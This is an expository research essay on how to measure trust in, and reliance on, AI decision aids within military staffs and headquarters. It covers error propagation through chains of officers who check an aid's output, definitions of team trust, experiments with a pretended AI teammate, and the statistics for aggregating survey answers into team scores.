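# Measuring trust in AI decision aids across military teams and headquarters

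## How a military staff comes to rely on a machine's output

Military headquarters now use AI software to estimate where an enemy is, draft plans and condense reports. Such software is called a decision aid because it gives estimates, options, drafts or recommendations to the people who make the decision. Much of the research on trust in these aids covers one person using one machine. Trust is harder to study in a headquarters, because one section may query the aid, another may build on the answer, and a commander may approve a product that no longer shows where its parts came from. Anyone assessing whether a headquarters trusts its aid, or relies on it well, first needs to know how its staff pass work to one another.

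### What a headquarters does

A headquarters consists of a commander and the staff who gather information, plan and pass on orders for the commander. Richards and Arrington (2026) argue in *The Machine Staff* that staffs exist because no commander can absorb all the changing intelligence, the state of friendly forces, the terrain and the supply problems while continuing to make decisions. Armies therefore divide the work among staff sections, each of which follows one part of the situation and turns what it learns into a judgement the commander can use.

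Western forces number their staff sections. Usually 1 is personnel, 2 intelligence, 3 operations, 4 logistics and 5 plans, and a letter in front gives the level: S for a battalion or brigade, G for a division and above, and J for a joint headquarters, which combines several services. "The J2" is therefore the intelligence directorate of a joint headquarters. Each section keeps a running estimate, an up-to-date assessment of its own area. Richards and Arrington call this estimate the basic unit of staff work.

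Staff sections working alone tend not to share what they know, so headquarters also set up groups that draw on several sections. According to Joint Staff J7's *Joint Headquarters Organization, Staff Integration, and Battle Rhythm* (2019), a paper by a US military training team, planning teams form around a single problem and usually dissolve when they have solved it. Working groups last longer and provide expertise to several planning teams at once, and boards chaired by the commander or a delegate give guidance and decisions. A joint headquarters may list more than 100 such groups and run 30 to 40 of them at a time. No logistics or intelligence expert can attend all of those meetings, so J7 concludes that written staff estimates have to be complete. When the expert is absent, people who rely on the estimate have its conclusion but no chance to ask how anyone reached it.

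### From mission analysis to a signed order

NATO land forces up to corps level plan in seven steps, which CIMIC-COE, a NATO-accredited centre for civil-military cooperation, sets out in its handbook:

1. Receipt of mission. An order arrives from the higher headquarters. The staff collects what it already knows and lists what it still has to find out.
2. Mission analysis. The staff works out what the unit must achieve and why, then weighs the factors that bear on it. The commander gives guidance, which can include the criteria for judging options later.
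3. Development of courses of action. A course of action is one possible way of doing the job. Planners draw up several, along with the enemy's most likely and most dangerous moves.
4. Analysis. The staff runs each option against selected enemy moves, looking for difficulties and probable consequences.
5. Comparison. The staff scores the options against the commander's criteria and settles on the one it will recommend.
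6. Commander's decision.
7. Transition. The staff turns the chosen option into an order, and the planning cell hands it to the cell that runs current operations.

An intelligence estimate made early in this sequence affects many later steps. CIMIC-COE lists other sections' running estimates among the inputs to every step from the third to the seventh. The fourth step guards against many faults, but it tests the friendly plan against the staff's picture of the enemy, so if that picture is wrong, the plan may pass for the wrong reason. The briefing before the commander's decision is no more likely to expose the error. CIMIC-COE's outline for it includes the mission, conclusions from the intelligence picture, facts and assumptions, risks, and a summary of the analysis for each option, but not which tool produced a given conclusion.

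Staffs also omit steps when time is short. According to the foreword of *Military Decisionmaking Process*, an older US Army handbook on the American version of this procedure, this is common because planning time is often extremely limited, both on operations and at the Army's training centres.

### Where AI aids now enter the work

The best-known American aid is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which fuses data streams and intelligence for commanders and speeds up targeting. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that a senior Pentagon official put its users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. The growth coincided with the campaign against Iran, in which Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day, according to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. This gives some idea of the pace, though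 it doesn't account for how many people shared the checking.

Maven also came to be used outside targeting. In September, Edwards (2026) reported in *Cameron Stanley* that it supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. A month later, Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the Marine Corps had opened it to all its commands. If the intelligence and logistics sections both draw on Maven, a planner who sees that their estimates agree may think two sources support the conclusion when only one does.

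Other aids produce options directly. In June 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, launched Agent Network with its Pacific, Southern and European commands, according to its announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Richards and Arrington say it continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and gives commanders options within seconds, while people still choose the targets. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, lists operational planning among the system's intended uses.

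Military staffs can also use general-purpose chatbots. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In August the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil, which is available for controlled unclassified information (sensitive material that is not secret), according to Oliverio (2026, *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*). When an officer copies a paragraph from a chatbot into a running estimate, it looks like any other paragraph.

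Richards and Arrington recount a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system built courses of action in under a minute. Evaluators rated 97% of its solutions viable, meaning roughly that the plan could work given limits such as fuel and the forces at hand. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their solutions were rated viable. The AI system came from a single vendor, which had cleaned the data and translated the narrative material before the software received the problem, and the whole trial was a two-week sprint. One operator called the machine's output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. The figures also don't measure how reliably a busy staff would pick out the unworkable 3%, which becomes the more pressing question when the rest of the plans are sound.

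Adoption is uneven. Myers (2026), in *The Army wants its units to use more data*, reported in November that many Army units are not built to do so. But the trend toward greater use is clear enough that Richards and Arrington argue for smaller staffs, with fewer of the people who now produce information. They worry that a small staff would cope badly with a severed network or the loss of a section chief. A smaller staff probably also has fewer people who might notice a wrong estimate.

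### Three officers and one estimate

Suppose an intelligence officer asks a decision aid for the enemy's likely positions, and it returns a map. The officer looks the map over and signs off on it, and it becomes part of the intelligence section's estimate. A plans officer uses the estimate to develop a course of action that sends the main force through a valley where the map shows no enemy. A commander hears the briefing and approves the plan.

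All three have now relied on the aid, but only one has used it directly. The plans officer and the commander relied on it through a colleague's product, and they may not know that software contributed to that product. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) similarly distinguishes active users of a technology from passive users, whose dealings with others pass through it. It cites research in which trust in the technology affected both groups.

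Trust and reliance need separate definitions to be measured in this chain. Trust is an attitude, the willingness to depend on someone or something under uncertainty. The National Academies committee used a similar definition from the researchers Lee and See (2004), who defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour. An officer relies on an output if a different output would have changed the officer's own work. If the intelligence officer had already plotted the enemy from patrol reports and would have kept that map whatever the aid returned, the officer did not rely on the aid, even if the two maps match exactly.

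Either can occur without the other.

- Trust without reliance: the intelligence officer thinks the aid is excellent, but a reconnaissance patrol has the enemy in sight, so the officer plots the patrol's report and never opens the aid.
- Reliance without trust: the officer has caught the aid in two bad errors this week and thinks poorly of it. The briefing starts in twenty minutes, no patrol has reported, and the aid's positions go on the map.

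Such cases are not unusual. In Lee and See's framework, as the National Academies committee summarises it, trust combines with self-confidence and other attitudes to form an intention, and workload and task demands then also affect what the person does. A trust score therefore measures only one of several causes of reliance. The committee also observed that many studies define or measure trust as reliance, or as compliance with the machine's recommendations. Such a study would record the officer with the patrol report as distrustful and the officer with twenty minutes left as trusting, when the opposite is true of each.

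Appropriate reliance means using an output when it is right and rejecting or correcting it when it is wrong. *Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026), which is about Pentagon offices that produce papers and decision briefs, lists two opposite failures among the risks of automating staff work. Staff may distrust valid machine outputs, or they may give in to automation bias under high stress and accept outputs without proper scrutiny. *Operational Art In The Digital Age* (Hochfellner, 2026) raises the same concern about uncritical reliance in the headquarters that turn strategic aims into military operations, and recommends planning exercises with compulsory pauses for reflection.

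Under this definition, whether reliance was appropriate depends on whether the output was right, which the officer does not know at the time. Researchers can score it only afterwards, or in an exercise where they know the true answer. The definition also covers only one output at a time, which can be too narrow for a staff. The committee quotes the researchers Chiou and Lee's argument that people may do well to rely on an AI that performs a task worse than they would, because it frees them for something more important. An intelligence officer who accepts the AI's mediocre map of a quiet sector to spend the hour on the main attack may be helping the headquarters, even if the decision looks poor when judged on the map alone.

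### What happens to errors along the chain

To illustrate why the chain matters, suppose the aid's estimate is wrong in 10% of cases, each officer catches 80% of the errors they check for, and the commander adds no check.

The aid gets 100 of 1,000 estimates wrong. The intelligence officer checks all 1,000, catches 80 of the errors and passes on 20. If the plans officer also checks every estimate against the evidence, and the two checks are independent, the plans officer catches 16 of the 20, and four errors (0.4% of all estimates) reach the approved plan.

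A plans officer who is short of time and relies on the intelligence section's sign-off might check only one case in four. Of the 20 wrong estimates, 5 would then get a second check, which would catch 4, and the other 16 would go through. That is a rate of 1.6%, four times as high as when the plans officer checks every case, with the same software and the same skill at spotting errors.

In general, the share of cases that carry an error through is

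$$e \times (1 - c_1 d_1) \times (1 - c_2 d_2)$$

where $e$ is the aid's error rate, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the shares of cases that the two officers check, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the shares of errors they catch when they do check. Lowering $c_2$ from 1 to 0.25 raises the last factor from 0.2 to 0.8. If the intelligence officer also slackens to one case in four, on the theory that plans will look at it again anyway, the result is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 6.4%.

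The model is crude. It leaves out false alarms, where an officer rejects a correct estimate, and it treats every estimate as either right or wrong. It also assumes that the officer picks which cases to check at random, but an officer who is good at spotting suspicious maps would do better than 1.6%.

Still, if a questionnaire asked both officers how much they trust the aid, before the plans officer cut back on checking and again afterwards, both scores might stay the same. The aid is as good as it was, and the plans officer may never have seen its screen. The change was in how much one officer depended on the other. A trust question has a referent, the person, group or system it asks about, and a question whose referent is the aid would not measure that change.

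Errors can also get through when both officers check every case. Suppose each officer, tested alone, catches 80 of the aid's 100 errors. Because they trained at the same school and consult the same reports, they tend to miss the same ones. The plans officer's 80 catches include only 4 of the 20 errors that the intelligence officer misses, so 16 errors get through and the rate is again 1.6%. A researcher who knew exactly how often each officer checked and how well each did alone, but assumed that their misses were independent, would predict 0.4%.

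### The argument for measuring above the individual

The example is one instance of an argument with three premises:

1. Decisions in a headquarters are joint products.
2. Joint reliance on an aid is not the sum of individual attitudes towards it.
3. Members' attitudes and checks are not independent of one another.

If all three hold, a researcher studying how a headquarters relies on an aid has to measure the pair, the section, or the chain from query to approval, as well as the individual. In 2022 the National Academies committee asked for this kind of shift, towards measures and statistical models that treat trust as emerging from interacting pairs and from networks spanning several levels of command.

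The first premise is the least controversial, since the seven-step process is designed to make joint products. It could weaken if an aid gives a commander options within seconds, because this may cut out some of the people in between. A commander who alone queries the aid and makes the decision is close to the case that researchers already know how to study.

The second premise rules out the easiest method, which is to give everyone a trust questionnaire and add up or average the answers. Attitudes are only one cause of behaviour, and the chance that an error passes through the whole chain is the product of the chances at each step. On this premise alone, though, individual measurement would still work fairly well. A researcher could test each officer separately for how often they check and how many errors they catch, put the results into the formula, and get the right answer.

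The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise. The plans officer who checks one case in four beside a trusted colleague might check every case when alone in a laboratory with the raw output, and the separate test would then give the wrong $c_2$. If the two officers share blind spots, the formula itself fails, because it multiplies their miss rates as if their misses were independent. How strongly colleagues' checks depend on each other in a working staff is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between a crew of three and a headquarters of several hundred. If the dependence is slight, 0.4% would be about right, and testing officers one at a time would be enough.

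## What "team trust" in a decision aid can mean

If three officers' checks depend on one another, a survey of how much each officer trusts the aid will miss part of what lets an error through. Researchers use "team trust" to mean several different things, and the same staff can score high on one and low on another. Four of these meanings matter for a decision aid.

| Name | Who trusts | Whom or what | Sample item, rated from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree) |
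|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the aid | One member | The aid | "I am willing to base my work on the aid's estimates." |
| Trust in the user | One member | A colleague who uses the aid | "I am willing to build on this officer's estimates when the aid contributed to them." |
| Trust in the whole team | One member | The team, counting the aid as part of it | "I am willing to depend on what this team and its aid produce together." |
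| Shared trust in the aid | The team | The aid | "In this team, we are willing to base our work on the aid's estimates." |

These items are unvalidated illustrations. An officer who agrees with the last one is only reporting an impression of the team, which may be wrong. The team shares trust in the aid only if its members give similar answers, and how similar they must be is a statistical question.

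Suppose three officers rate their trust in the aid behind the map that showed no enemy in the valley. The intelligence officer, who has found two bad errors in its output this week, gives it 2 out of 5. The plans officer has never opened it but has heard good things and gives it 4, and so does the commander. The average is 3.3, although only the intelligence officer's score comes from experience.

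Trust in the user looks higher. The plans officer and the commander both rate the intelligence officer, giving scores of 5 and 4 respectively. The intelligence officer has nobody to rate, since no one else in the chain uses the aid. However, the plans officer may learn only from the item that software contributed to the estimate. A researcher who wants to know the attitude that shaped the plan should therefore ask about the colleague's estimates first and mention the aid afterwards.

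All three officers might rate their trust in the whole team at 4, though perhaps only the intelligence officer counts the aid as part of the team. They don't share a view of the aid itself, which they rate 2, 4 and 4. A report that "team trust is 4 out of 5" would be accurate but would hide the doubts of the one officer who knows the aid.

### Level and referent

The four meanings differ in referent, which is who or what is trusted, and in level, which is whether a person, a team or an organisation does the trusting. *At What Level (and in Whom) We Trust*, Fulmer and Gelfand's 2012 review of 375 papers on trust in organisations, separated the two. Trust in the aid, trust in the user and trust in the whole team are all at the individual level but have different referents. Shared trust in the aid has the same referent as trust in the aid, but is at the team level. Much of the confusion comes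 from the word "team", which can mean either the party that trusts or the party that is trusted.

Fulmer and Gelfand define trust at every level as positive expectations of the referent (whoever or whatever is trusted) and a willingness to accept vulnerability to it. For a team to trust something, its members must sufficiently share those expectations and that willingness. This assumes that trust has the same core meaning for a team as for a person, which they say researchers still had to test directly. They also found that many published definitions left out the referent, even in studies of trust in a leader or an organisation.

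Their review covers trust in people and groups of people, so machines have to be added as another kind of referent. The closest case it covers is probably a team's shared trust in an organisation, since there too the team trusts something other than its own members. Their summary of the known causes of each kind of trust lists none for that case, so a researcher studying shared trust in an aid can't simply borrow results from the human equivalent.

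Most work on team trust concerns members' trust in one another rather than in an aid. Feitosa, Grossman and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring team trust*, define team trust as a shared state in which members believe in each other's competence and are willing to be vulnerable in more than task matters. They call it emergent and dynamic because individual views take time to converge and continue to change afterwards. This makes the concept hard to apply to a headquarters' short-lived planning teams. A high team trust score also does not measure trust in the aid unless members consider the aid a teammate.

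Feitosa and colleagues found 46 measures of trust in the literature. In their meta-analysis of 118 studies, the referent of the measure did not significantly change how strongly trust correlated with team performance. The referent still matters for a decision aid, because two measures can correlate equally well with performance yet measure different things. The plans officer's ratings of 4 for the aid and 5 for the colleague, for example, are about trust in different things.

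### Pairs and networks

A staff also contains relationships that are missed when only its individual members and the team as a whole are considered. Ulfert, Georganta and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping a multidisciplinary understanding of team trust in human-AI teams*, searched the psychology and computer science literature and found 186 articles, of which only four dealt with trust across the whole human-AI team. They proposed a framework in which trust develops towards individuals, pairs and the whole team. In each case, trust consists of a belief about how trustworthy the individual, pair or team is and a belief about the trust relationship with them.

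Three officers and one aid make four individuals, six pairs and one team. A team of $n$ members has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so a headquarters of 200 people with a single aid would have 20,100. No survey could cover them all, so a researcher would have to choose the pairs through which estimates pass.

Ulfert and colleagues argue in their framework that team members form beliefs about pairs they do not belong to, and that these beliefs affect their trust in the whole team. This fits the headquarters problem especially well, because a commander may have a view of the intelligence officer and the aid as a pair that differs from their view of either alone. A careful officer with a mediocre aid may be a sounder combination than a hurried officer with an excellent one. The sample item for trust in the user is an attempt to measure trust in this combination.

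The rest of the framework is harder to apply to a decision aid. Ulfert and colleagues treat the AI as also trusting its teammates, with numerical estimates of their ability, integrity and benevolence. An aid that returns a map on request has no such estimates. The framework also covers only how trust first forms, and it offers propositions for others to test.

In 2021 Huang and colleagues described trust in larger groups as a network, which they called distributed dynamic team trust. It is distributed because different members trust different people and machines, and dynamic because those relationships change. The National Academies committee traced the idea to the research on active and passive users of a technology. *Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust* (Hunt, Baber and colleagues, 2023) summarises the method as identifying the context and the people with a stake in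 it, then defining and measuring the trust relationships in the network. This suits the three officers well because it can include a commander who depends on the aid only through two other people. Researchers could also use such a network to study how trust passes from one member to another.

Walliser and colleagues later distinguished component-level trust, which is trust in one member or machine, from system-wide trust, which is trust in the whole arrangement. Hunt and colleagues connect these terms to Huang's network. They treat component-level trust as one member's running estimate of another's capability, predictability and integrity in the current situation. Their working hypothesis is that the weakest component limits system-wide trust, but that a task needing only some members requires enough trust only among those members.

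Suppose the commander rates their trust in the aid at 2 and in the intelligence officer at 5. The weakest-component hypothesis caps the commander's trust in the two together at 2, while an average would be 3.5. But the commander might reasonably answer 4, because catching the aid's errors is part of the officer's job. The hypothesis seems better suited to the search missions with robots that Hunt and colleagues have in mind, where one member's failure may halt the work, than to a chain in which one member checks another. Hunt and colleagues proposed an experiment but reported no results.

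### Two experiments with a pretended AI

Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *Would you trust an AI team member?*, tested whether people trust a team less when one member is an AI. Their first experiment used 247 two-member teams of students at a German university. Each pair worked by text chat for an imaginary smartphone company, designing a fitness app for students and one for people over 65, in either order. One member was the designer and the other the software developer, and each had facts the other lacked. For every feature of the app, the pair chose from three options, one of which was correct.

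In just under half of the pairs, the researchers told the participants that the developer was an AI. A student actually played the part, because AI systems at the time could not hold a natural conversation, though they now can. Developers in both groups had practised the same chat rules, such as sticking to facts and avoiding emotions, so the groups differed mainly in whether the participants believed the developer was an AI.

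After the first app, the designers rated the developer's trustworthiness, with items such as "My team member shows a great deal of integrity". After the second, they completed a 12-item scale of interpersonal trust. The researchers later dropped one item that performed poorly. The scale covers both cognitive trust, which rests on judgements of competence and reliability, and affective trust, which rests on closeness. All ratings ran from 1 to 5.

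Designers who believed their partner was an AI found the partner less trustworthy, and those who found the partner less trustworthy reported less interpersonal trust. Cognitive trust averaged 3.95 in the pairs with a supposed AI and 4.25 in the others, while affective trust did not differ significantly. Trust in the team as a whole was also lower in the pairs with a supposed AI, at 3.80 against 4.00, but this difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.061).

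The students who played the AI also trusted their partners less than the other developers did, with interpersonal trust of 3.57 against 3.85. Both groups worked with human designers, so doubts about machines cannot directly explain the difference. Pretending to be a machine may be alienating, or designers may have written more coldly to a partner they believed was an AI. Either way, some of the gap may come from how the pair got on, which would not carry over to an officer reading a map.

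The second experiment added a marketing expert to each team, with 106 three-member teams from the German university and a Dutch one. The developer was again presented as an AI in some teams. Members now rated both teammates and filled in a separate scale about "my team". The researchers averaged the designer's and marketing expert's answers to get a score for each team.

In the trios, there was no significant difference in trust towards the developer or the team. Members who trusted their teammates more also trusted the team more, whether or not one teammate was a supposed AI. Georganta and Ulfert suggest several untested explanations for the different results in pairs and trios. Someone alone with an AI may struggle to see the two of them as a group, and designers in those pairs did identify less with their team. They may also have expected more from a machine and been disappointed. In the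 trios, the AI's role and expertise may have mattered more to people than the fact that it was an AI.

Part of the explanation may be arithmetical. In a pair, "my team" is the respondent and one other member, so a low opinion of the AI lowers trust in the team almost directly. A trio includes another human, who can raise the score. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because cognitive trust in the developer alone was also nearly equal in the trios, at 3.93 for a supposed AI and 3.95 for a human.

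The contrast between the experiments is also weaker than it looks. The gap in cognitive trust fell from 0.30 in the pairs to 0.02 in the trios, but that fall is about 1.8 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 2, according to a rough calculation from the published averages and test statistics. The gap in affective trust towards the developer was larger in the trios, 0.23 against 0.11, but harder to detect because there were fewer teams. It is quite possible that team size matters here, but two experiments with different samples don't show that it does.

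The trios resemble a staff section more than the pairs do, because humans are in the majority. Otherwise, the experiments differed greatly from work in a headquarters. The participants were students with no chain of command, and even the longer experiment lasted only about an hour and a half. Everyone also dealt with the supposed AI directly, so nobody received its output through a colleague, as the plans officer does. The experiments measured a version of trust in the aid and of trust in the whole team, but did not measure trust in the user or shared trust in the aid.

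### Can anything but a person trust?

One might object that trust is an attitude, and that only people, not staff sections, have attitudes. On this view, "shared trust" in the aid is only a way of saying that several officers each trust it.

Fulmer and Gelfand can accept nearly all of this. Their definition of trust at the team level requires only a state that the members share, not a group mind. The remaining disagreement is over whether this shared state has effects that the separate attitudes do not. It might, because an officer who trusts the aid may never have to defend a map to others who also trust it, but would have to defend every map to sceptics and might check more carefully as a result. If so, the team's level of agreement would help a researcher predict checking even after accounting for each officer's own score. If it never helped, the critic would be right for practical purposes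 and researchers could drop the term.

The objection does hold against looser claims about a group's trust. Fulmer and Gelfand note that some studies attribute trust to a firm without indicating whether its members agree. Saying "The J2 trusts Maven" after asking only the director has the same fault.

Team trust can involve organisational structures as well as agreement among members. Lumineau and Schilke (2018) propose that these structures influence how much individuals trust, and that individuals' trust can in turn be reflected in structures. For example, a few cautious officers could start a headquarters rule about checking that still governs the work after they have all moved on. Such a rule isn't an attitude, so the critic need not call it trust. But it affects reliance, and a questionnaire for the present staff could miss its origin.

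### Tool or teammate

A more practical objection is that a decision aid is a tool, so scales written for teammates do not fit it. The team scale that Georganta and Ulfert used includes the item "My team is usually considerate of one another's feelings". An officer answering this about a team that includes a mapping program would either ignore the program or guess what the researcher wanted.

Definitions of a human-AI team partly support the objection. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (McGrath, Duenser and colleagues, 2024) requires at least one human and one autonomous machine that pursue a shared objective, depend on each other, have complementary abilities, and work together more than once, responding to each other's input over time. The intelligence officer's single request for a map does not meet these requirements. An AI agent that revises a course of action over several days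 as planners argue with it would come much closer, so whether the objection holds depends on the aid and on how the staff uses it.

Whether people call the aid a teammate is a separate matter. Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues (2023) report in *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* that some researchers want AI presented only as a tool, because the word "teammate" may create dangerous or misleading expectations. They reply that many such arguments confuse how people see an AI with what the people and the AI do together. They define "teamness" as the degree to which joint work produces results that nobody can split into separate contributions. An officer who sees the aid as just software might still work with it to produce an estimate that can't be split this way. That is a good reason to study the joint product, but it doesn't justify a question about feelings.

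Trust in the aid needs items of its own. Research on trust between people commonly divides trustworthiness into ability, integrity and benevolence, and a machine has no intentions that could be benevolent. As McGrath and colleagues recount, Lee and See therefore replaced these with three qualities that suit machines:

- Performance: how reliable and accurate the system is. An item might be "The aid's enemy positions are usually right."
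- Process: how well the way it works fits the situation and the user's goals. "The aid's method is suitable for this terrain and this enemy."
- Purpose: what its designers intended. "The developers built the aid for the kind of decision we use it for."

Questions about trust in the whole team are harder to fix, because the team includes both people and software. Cohen and colleagues point out that if the question says only "my team", some respondents may leave the AI out. Naming the AI may distort the answers by leading people to see it as more of a teammate than they otherwise would. A researcher with enough respondents could give each wording to a random half. The difference between the halves would show how much mentioning the AI matters, but not which wording measures trust more accurately.

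So the objection is largely right about using teammate scales to measure trust in the aid or shared trust in it. But it doesn't apply to measuring trust in the colleague who uses the aid, because that colleague is a person.

### A staff that trusts its aid and still checks it twice

Suppose every officer in a headquarters rates their trust in the aid 5 out of 5, but the headquarters' standing orders require two people to check each of the aid's estimates against the evidence before a planner may use it.

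We assume that the members' trust in the aid is high. Because they agree, their shared trust is also high on Fulmer and Gelfand's definition. The order restricts reliance, which is a behaviour, though it looks like distrust by the staff as a whole. Researchers who inferred low trust from the order would repeat the mistake of measuring an attitude by what people do.

Trust in the user is the one that is low, at least for this purpose. A single check would guard against the aid's errors, and the second guards against the first checker's. Trust, as defined, requires a willingness to depend on that colleague alone, and whoever orders the second check is unwilling to do so. This needn't mean that anyone thinks badly of the colleague. In the earlier example, one check left 2% of estimates wrong and two independent checks left 0.4%. A staff that cannot accept 2% would want a second check even if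 the first checker were a well-regarded officer.

Trust in the whole team is probably high, perhaps because of the two checks. An officer may be happy to depend on what the team and the aid produce together because more than one person checks each estimate before it reaches a plan.

The order might also come from a higher headquarters, or from predecessors who had a worse aid, and would then be poor evidence of how much the current staff trust the aid. A researcher could ask the officers whether they would drop the second check if the choice were theirs. If most would, the check is likely to be one of the first steps they skip when planning time runs short.

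## Turning individual answers into a team score

Suppose two staffs of five people rate the item "I am willing to base my work on the aid's estimates", this time from 1 to 7. Everyone in staff A answers 4. The members of staff B answer 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7. Both staffs average 4, but staff B has one member who would hardly use the aid and another who would accept almost any estimate it gave.

Whether 4 is a fair score for staff B depends on what the researcher means by a team's trust. *Functional Relations Among Constructs in the Same Content Domain at Different Levels* (Chan, 1998) describes five ways of building a group-level quantity from individual answers, called composition models. Four of them can apply to a single survey. Choosing among these four means choosing a definition of the team's trust as well as a statistic.

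| Model | The team's trust is... | Staff A | Staff B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | the average level, whatever the spread | 4 | 4 |
| Direct consensus | a level that the members share | 4 | no score |
| Referent-shift consensus | a shared view of what "we" are willing to do | needs a new question | needs a new question |
| Dispersion | how far the members differ | variance of 0 | variance of 6.5 |

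The additive model fits when each member's attitude contributes separately to the result. For example, in predicting how often a section will open the aid this week, an enthusiast's extra queries may make up for a sceptic's missing ones.

Fulmer and Gelfand's definition of team trust implies direct consensus. Under this definition, staff B has no team score because its members don't share a level of trust that an average could describe. A researcher would have to report that staff B lacks shared trust in the aid, not that it has moderate trust.

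Referent-shift consensus also requires agreement, but on a question about the group. Chan's example is the change from "I am confident that I can perform this task" to "I am confident that my team can perform this task". The same person can answer the two differently. All five members of staff B, including the officer who privately gives the aid a 1, might give 6 to "In this team, we are willing to base our work on the aid's estimates", because they can all see that the section uses it daily.

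The dispersion model studies the spread of answers within a team. Chan warns that researchers need a theory of what the spread represents and what it should predict, because people always differ somewhat, partly through random error. The fifth model covers processes, such as how a staff moves from disagreement to agreement, and needs repeated surveys.

Researchers have to choose before they write the questionnaire, since no statistic can turn "I" answers into "we" answers afterwards.

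### When one member's trust decides the result

Chan limited these models to cases where every member contributes to the score and no single member determines it. Headquarters often don't meet that condition. In the case of the empty valley, only the intelligence officer could decide whether the aid's map went into the estimate. That officer rated the aid 2 out of 5, but the average of 3.3 mostly reflected the ratings of two people who had no say in that decision.

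A better score would follow the staff's rule for accepting an AI output. If all five members of a board must accept an estimate, the least trusting member decides whether it gets through, so the natural score is the minimum. If five officers can each paste a chatbot's text into the same running estimate, the most trusting officer decides how much gets in, so the score should be the maximum. From the same five answers, Staff B would score 1 under the first rule and 7 under the second.

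Where several people have unequal influence, a researcher can weight their answers by role. With weights of 0.6 for the intelligence officer, 0.3 for the plans officer and 0.1 for the commander, the three officers score

$$0.6 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 4 = 2.8$$

A researcher who picks the weights after seeing the results can get almost any team score between 2 and 4. Weights fixed in advance, for example from the share of the aid's outputs that each officer handles, are much easier to defend.

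Minimum and maximum scores depend on how many people answer. If answers fall evenly across the seven points, the lowest of five answers averages about 1.7 and the lowest of twenty about 1.05. Judged by its minimum, a big section would look more distrustful than a small one even if its members were no different. These scores also rest on one person's answer, so a single careless tick can change them.

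### Agreement within one staff

Both consensus models need a way to decide whether members agree. The usual one is $r_{wg}$, which James, Demaree and Wolf (1983), in *Estimating Within-Group Interrater Reliability With and Without Response Bias*, set out in a report for the US Navy's research office. It compares the variance of the actual answers, $s^2$, with the variance that would result if everyone answered at random:

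$$r_{wg} = 1 - \frac{s^2}{(A^2 - 1)/12}$$

$A$ is the number of points on the scale. For seven points the denominator is $48/12 = 4$, so $r_{wg} = 1 - s^2/4$.

In staff A everyone gives the same answer, so $s^2 = 0$ and $r_{wg} = 1$. In staff B the answers differ from the average by −3, −2, 0, 2 and 3. The squares of these add up to 26, and dividing by one less than the number of people gives $s^2 = 6.5$. Then

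$$r_{wg} = 1 - \frac{6.5}{4} = -0.625$$

A negative value means that the members differ more than random answers would on average. Researchers conventionally replace it with 0, on the assumption that it comes from sampling error. *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners* (O'Neill, 2017) recounts the objection that this discards information, because a negative value may show that the group has split into camps. The convention is fairly reasonable for a staff of five. The variance of five random answers averages 4, with a standard deviation of 2, so a variance of 6.5 is not rare. In a section of fifty, a variance that high would be rare, and replacing the negative value with 0 would be a mistake.

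A split also differs from a general lack of agreement. In one group of ten officers, the five in intelligence might all answer 2 and the five in plans might all answer 6. Another ten might answer 1, 1, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7 and 7. Both groups average 4 and have an $r_{wg}$ of −0.11, but in the first, the members of each section agree perfectly, so a researcher should score the two sections separately. Chan recommends plotting the answers to look for such clusters before using any measure of spread. Searching for clusters after the survey risks false discoveries, but a headquarters has the advantage that its sections are defined beforehand.

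Many researchers require an $r_{wg}$ of at least 0.70. O'Neill traces this figure to little more than a phone call, and reports a graded alternative in which 0.31 to 0.50 is weak agreement, 0.51 to 0.70 is moderate and 0.71 to 0.90 is strong. The three officers who gave the aid 2, 4 and 4 out of 5 have an $r_{wg}$ of 0.33, which is weak agreement on this scale.

Long questionnaires make these thresholds far too easy to reach. For a scale of $J$ items the usual formula is

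$$r_{wg(J)} = \frac{J r}{J r + (1 - r)}$$

where $r$ is the single-item value worked out from the average item variance. If members' answers have a variance of 3 on each seven-point item, $r$ is 0.25, a lack of agreement by the graded standard. With twelve such items the formula gives 3/3.75, or 0.80, and the same staff now agrees strongly. A researcher who uses a long trust scale should report the single-item figure too. O'Neill advises giving several measures in any case. A simple one is the average distance from the mean, which is 2 points in staff B, against a suggested limit of 7/6, or about 1.2.

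Statistically significant agreement doesn't establish that a group shares a view either. Bliese's *Multilevel Models in R* examines answers about the importance of the mission from 49 groups averaging 42 people. Random answers would produce an $r_{wg(J)}$ above 0.35 only about one time in twenty, so the groups' average of 0.58 shows more agreement than chance would explain. But it is below the customary 0.70, and perhaps too low to call the view shared. Conversely, small groups rarely reach significance even when their members agree quite well.

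Officers can also give similar answers without holding similar views. If a commander has publicly championed the aid, every officer may answer 6 whatever they think. To address this, James and colleagues suggested replacing the random-answer variance with a smaller one that allows for a shared bias. In their simulated example, a five-point item with a variance of 0.28 has an $r_{wg}$ of 0.86 by the ordinary formula, but only 0.36 assuming a strong shared bias towards favourable answers. They admit that no method fully separates bias from real agreement, and recommend reporting the range. Because that range can be so wide, collecting answers anonymously would probably help more than any adjustment in a headquarters whose commander is known to favour the aid.

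### Differences between staffs

$r_{wg}$ describes one staff at a time. Researchers use two intraclass correlations, ICC(1) and ICC(2), to learn whether staffs differ. Both need data from many staffs.

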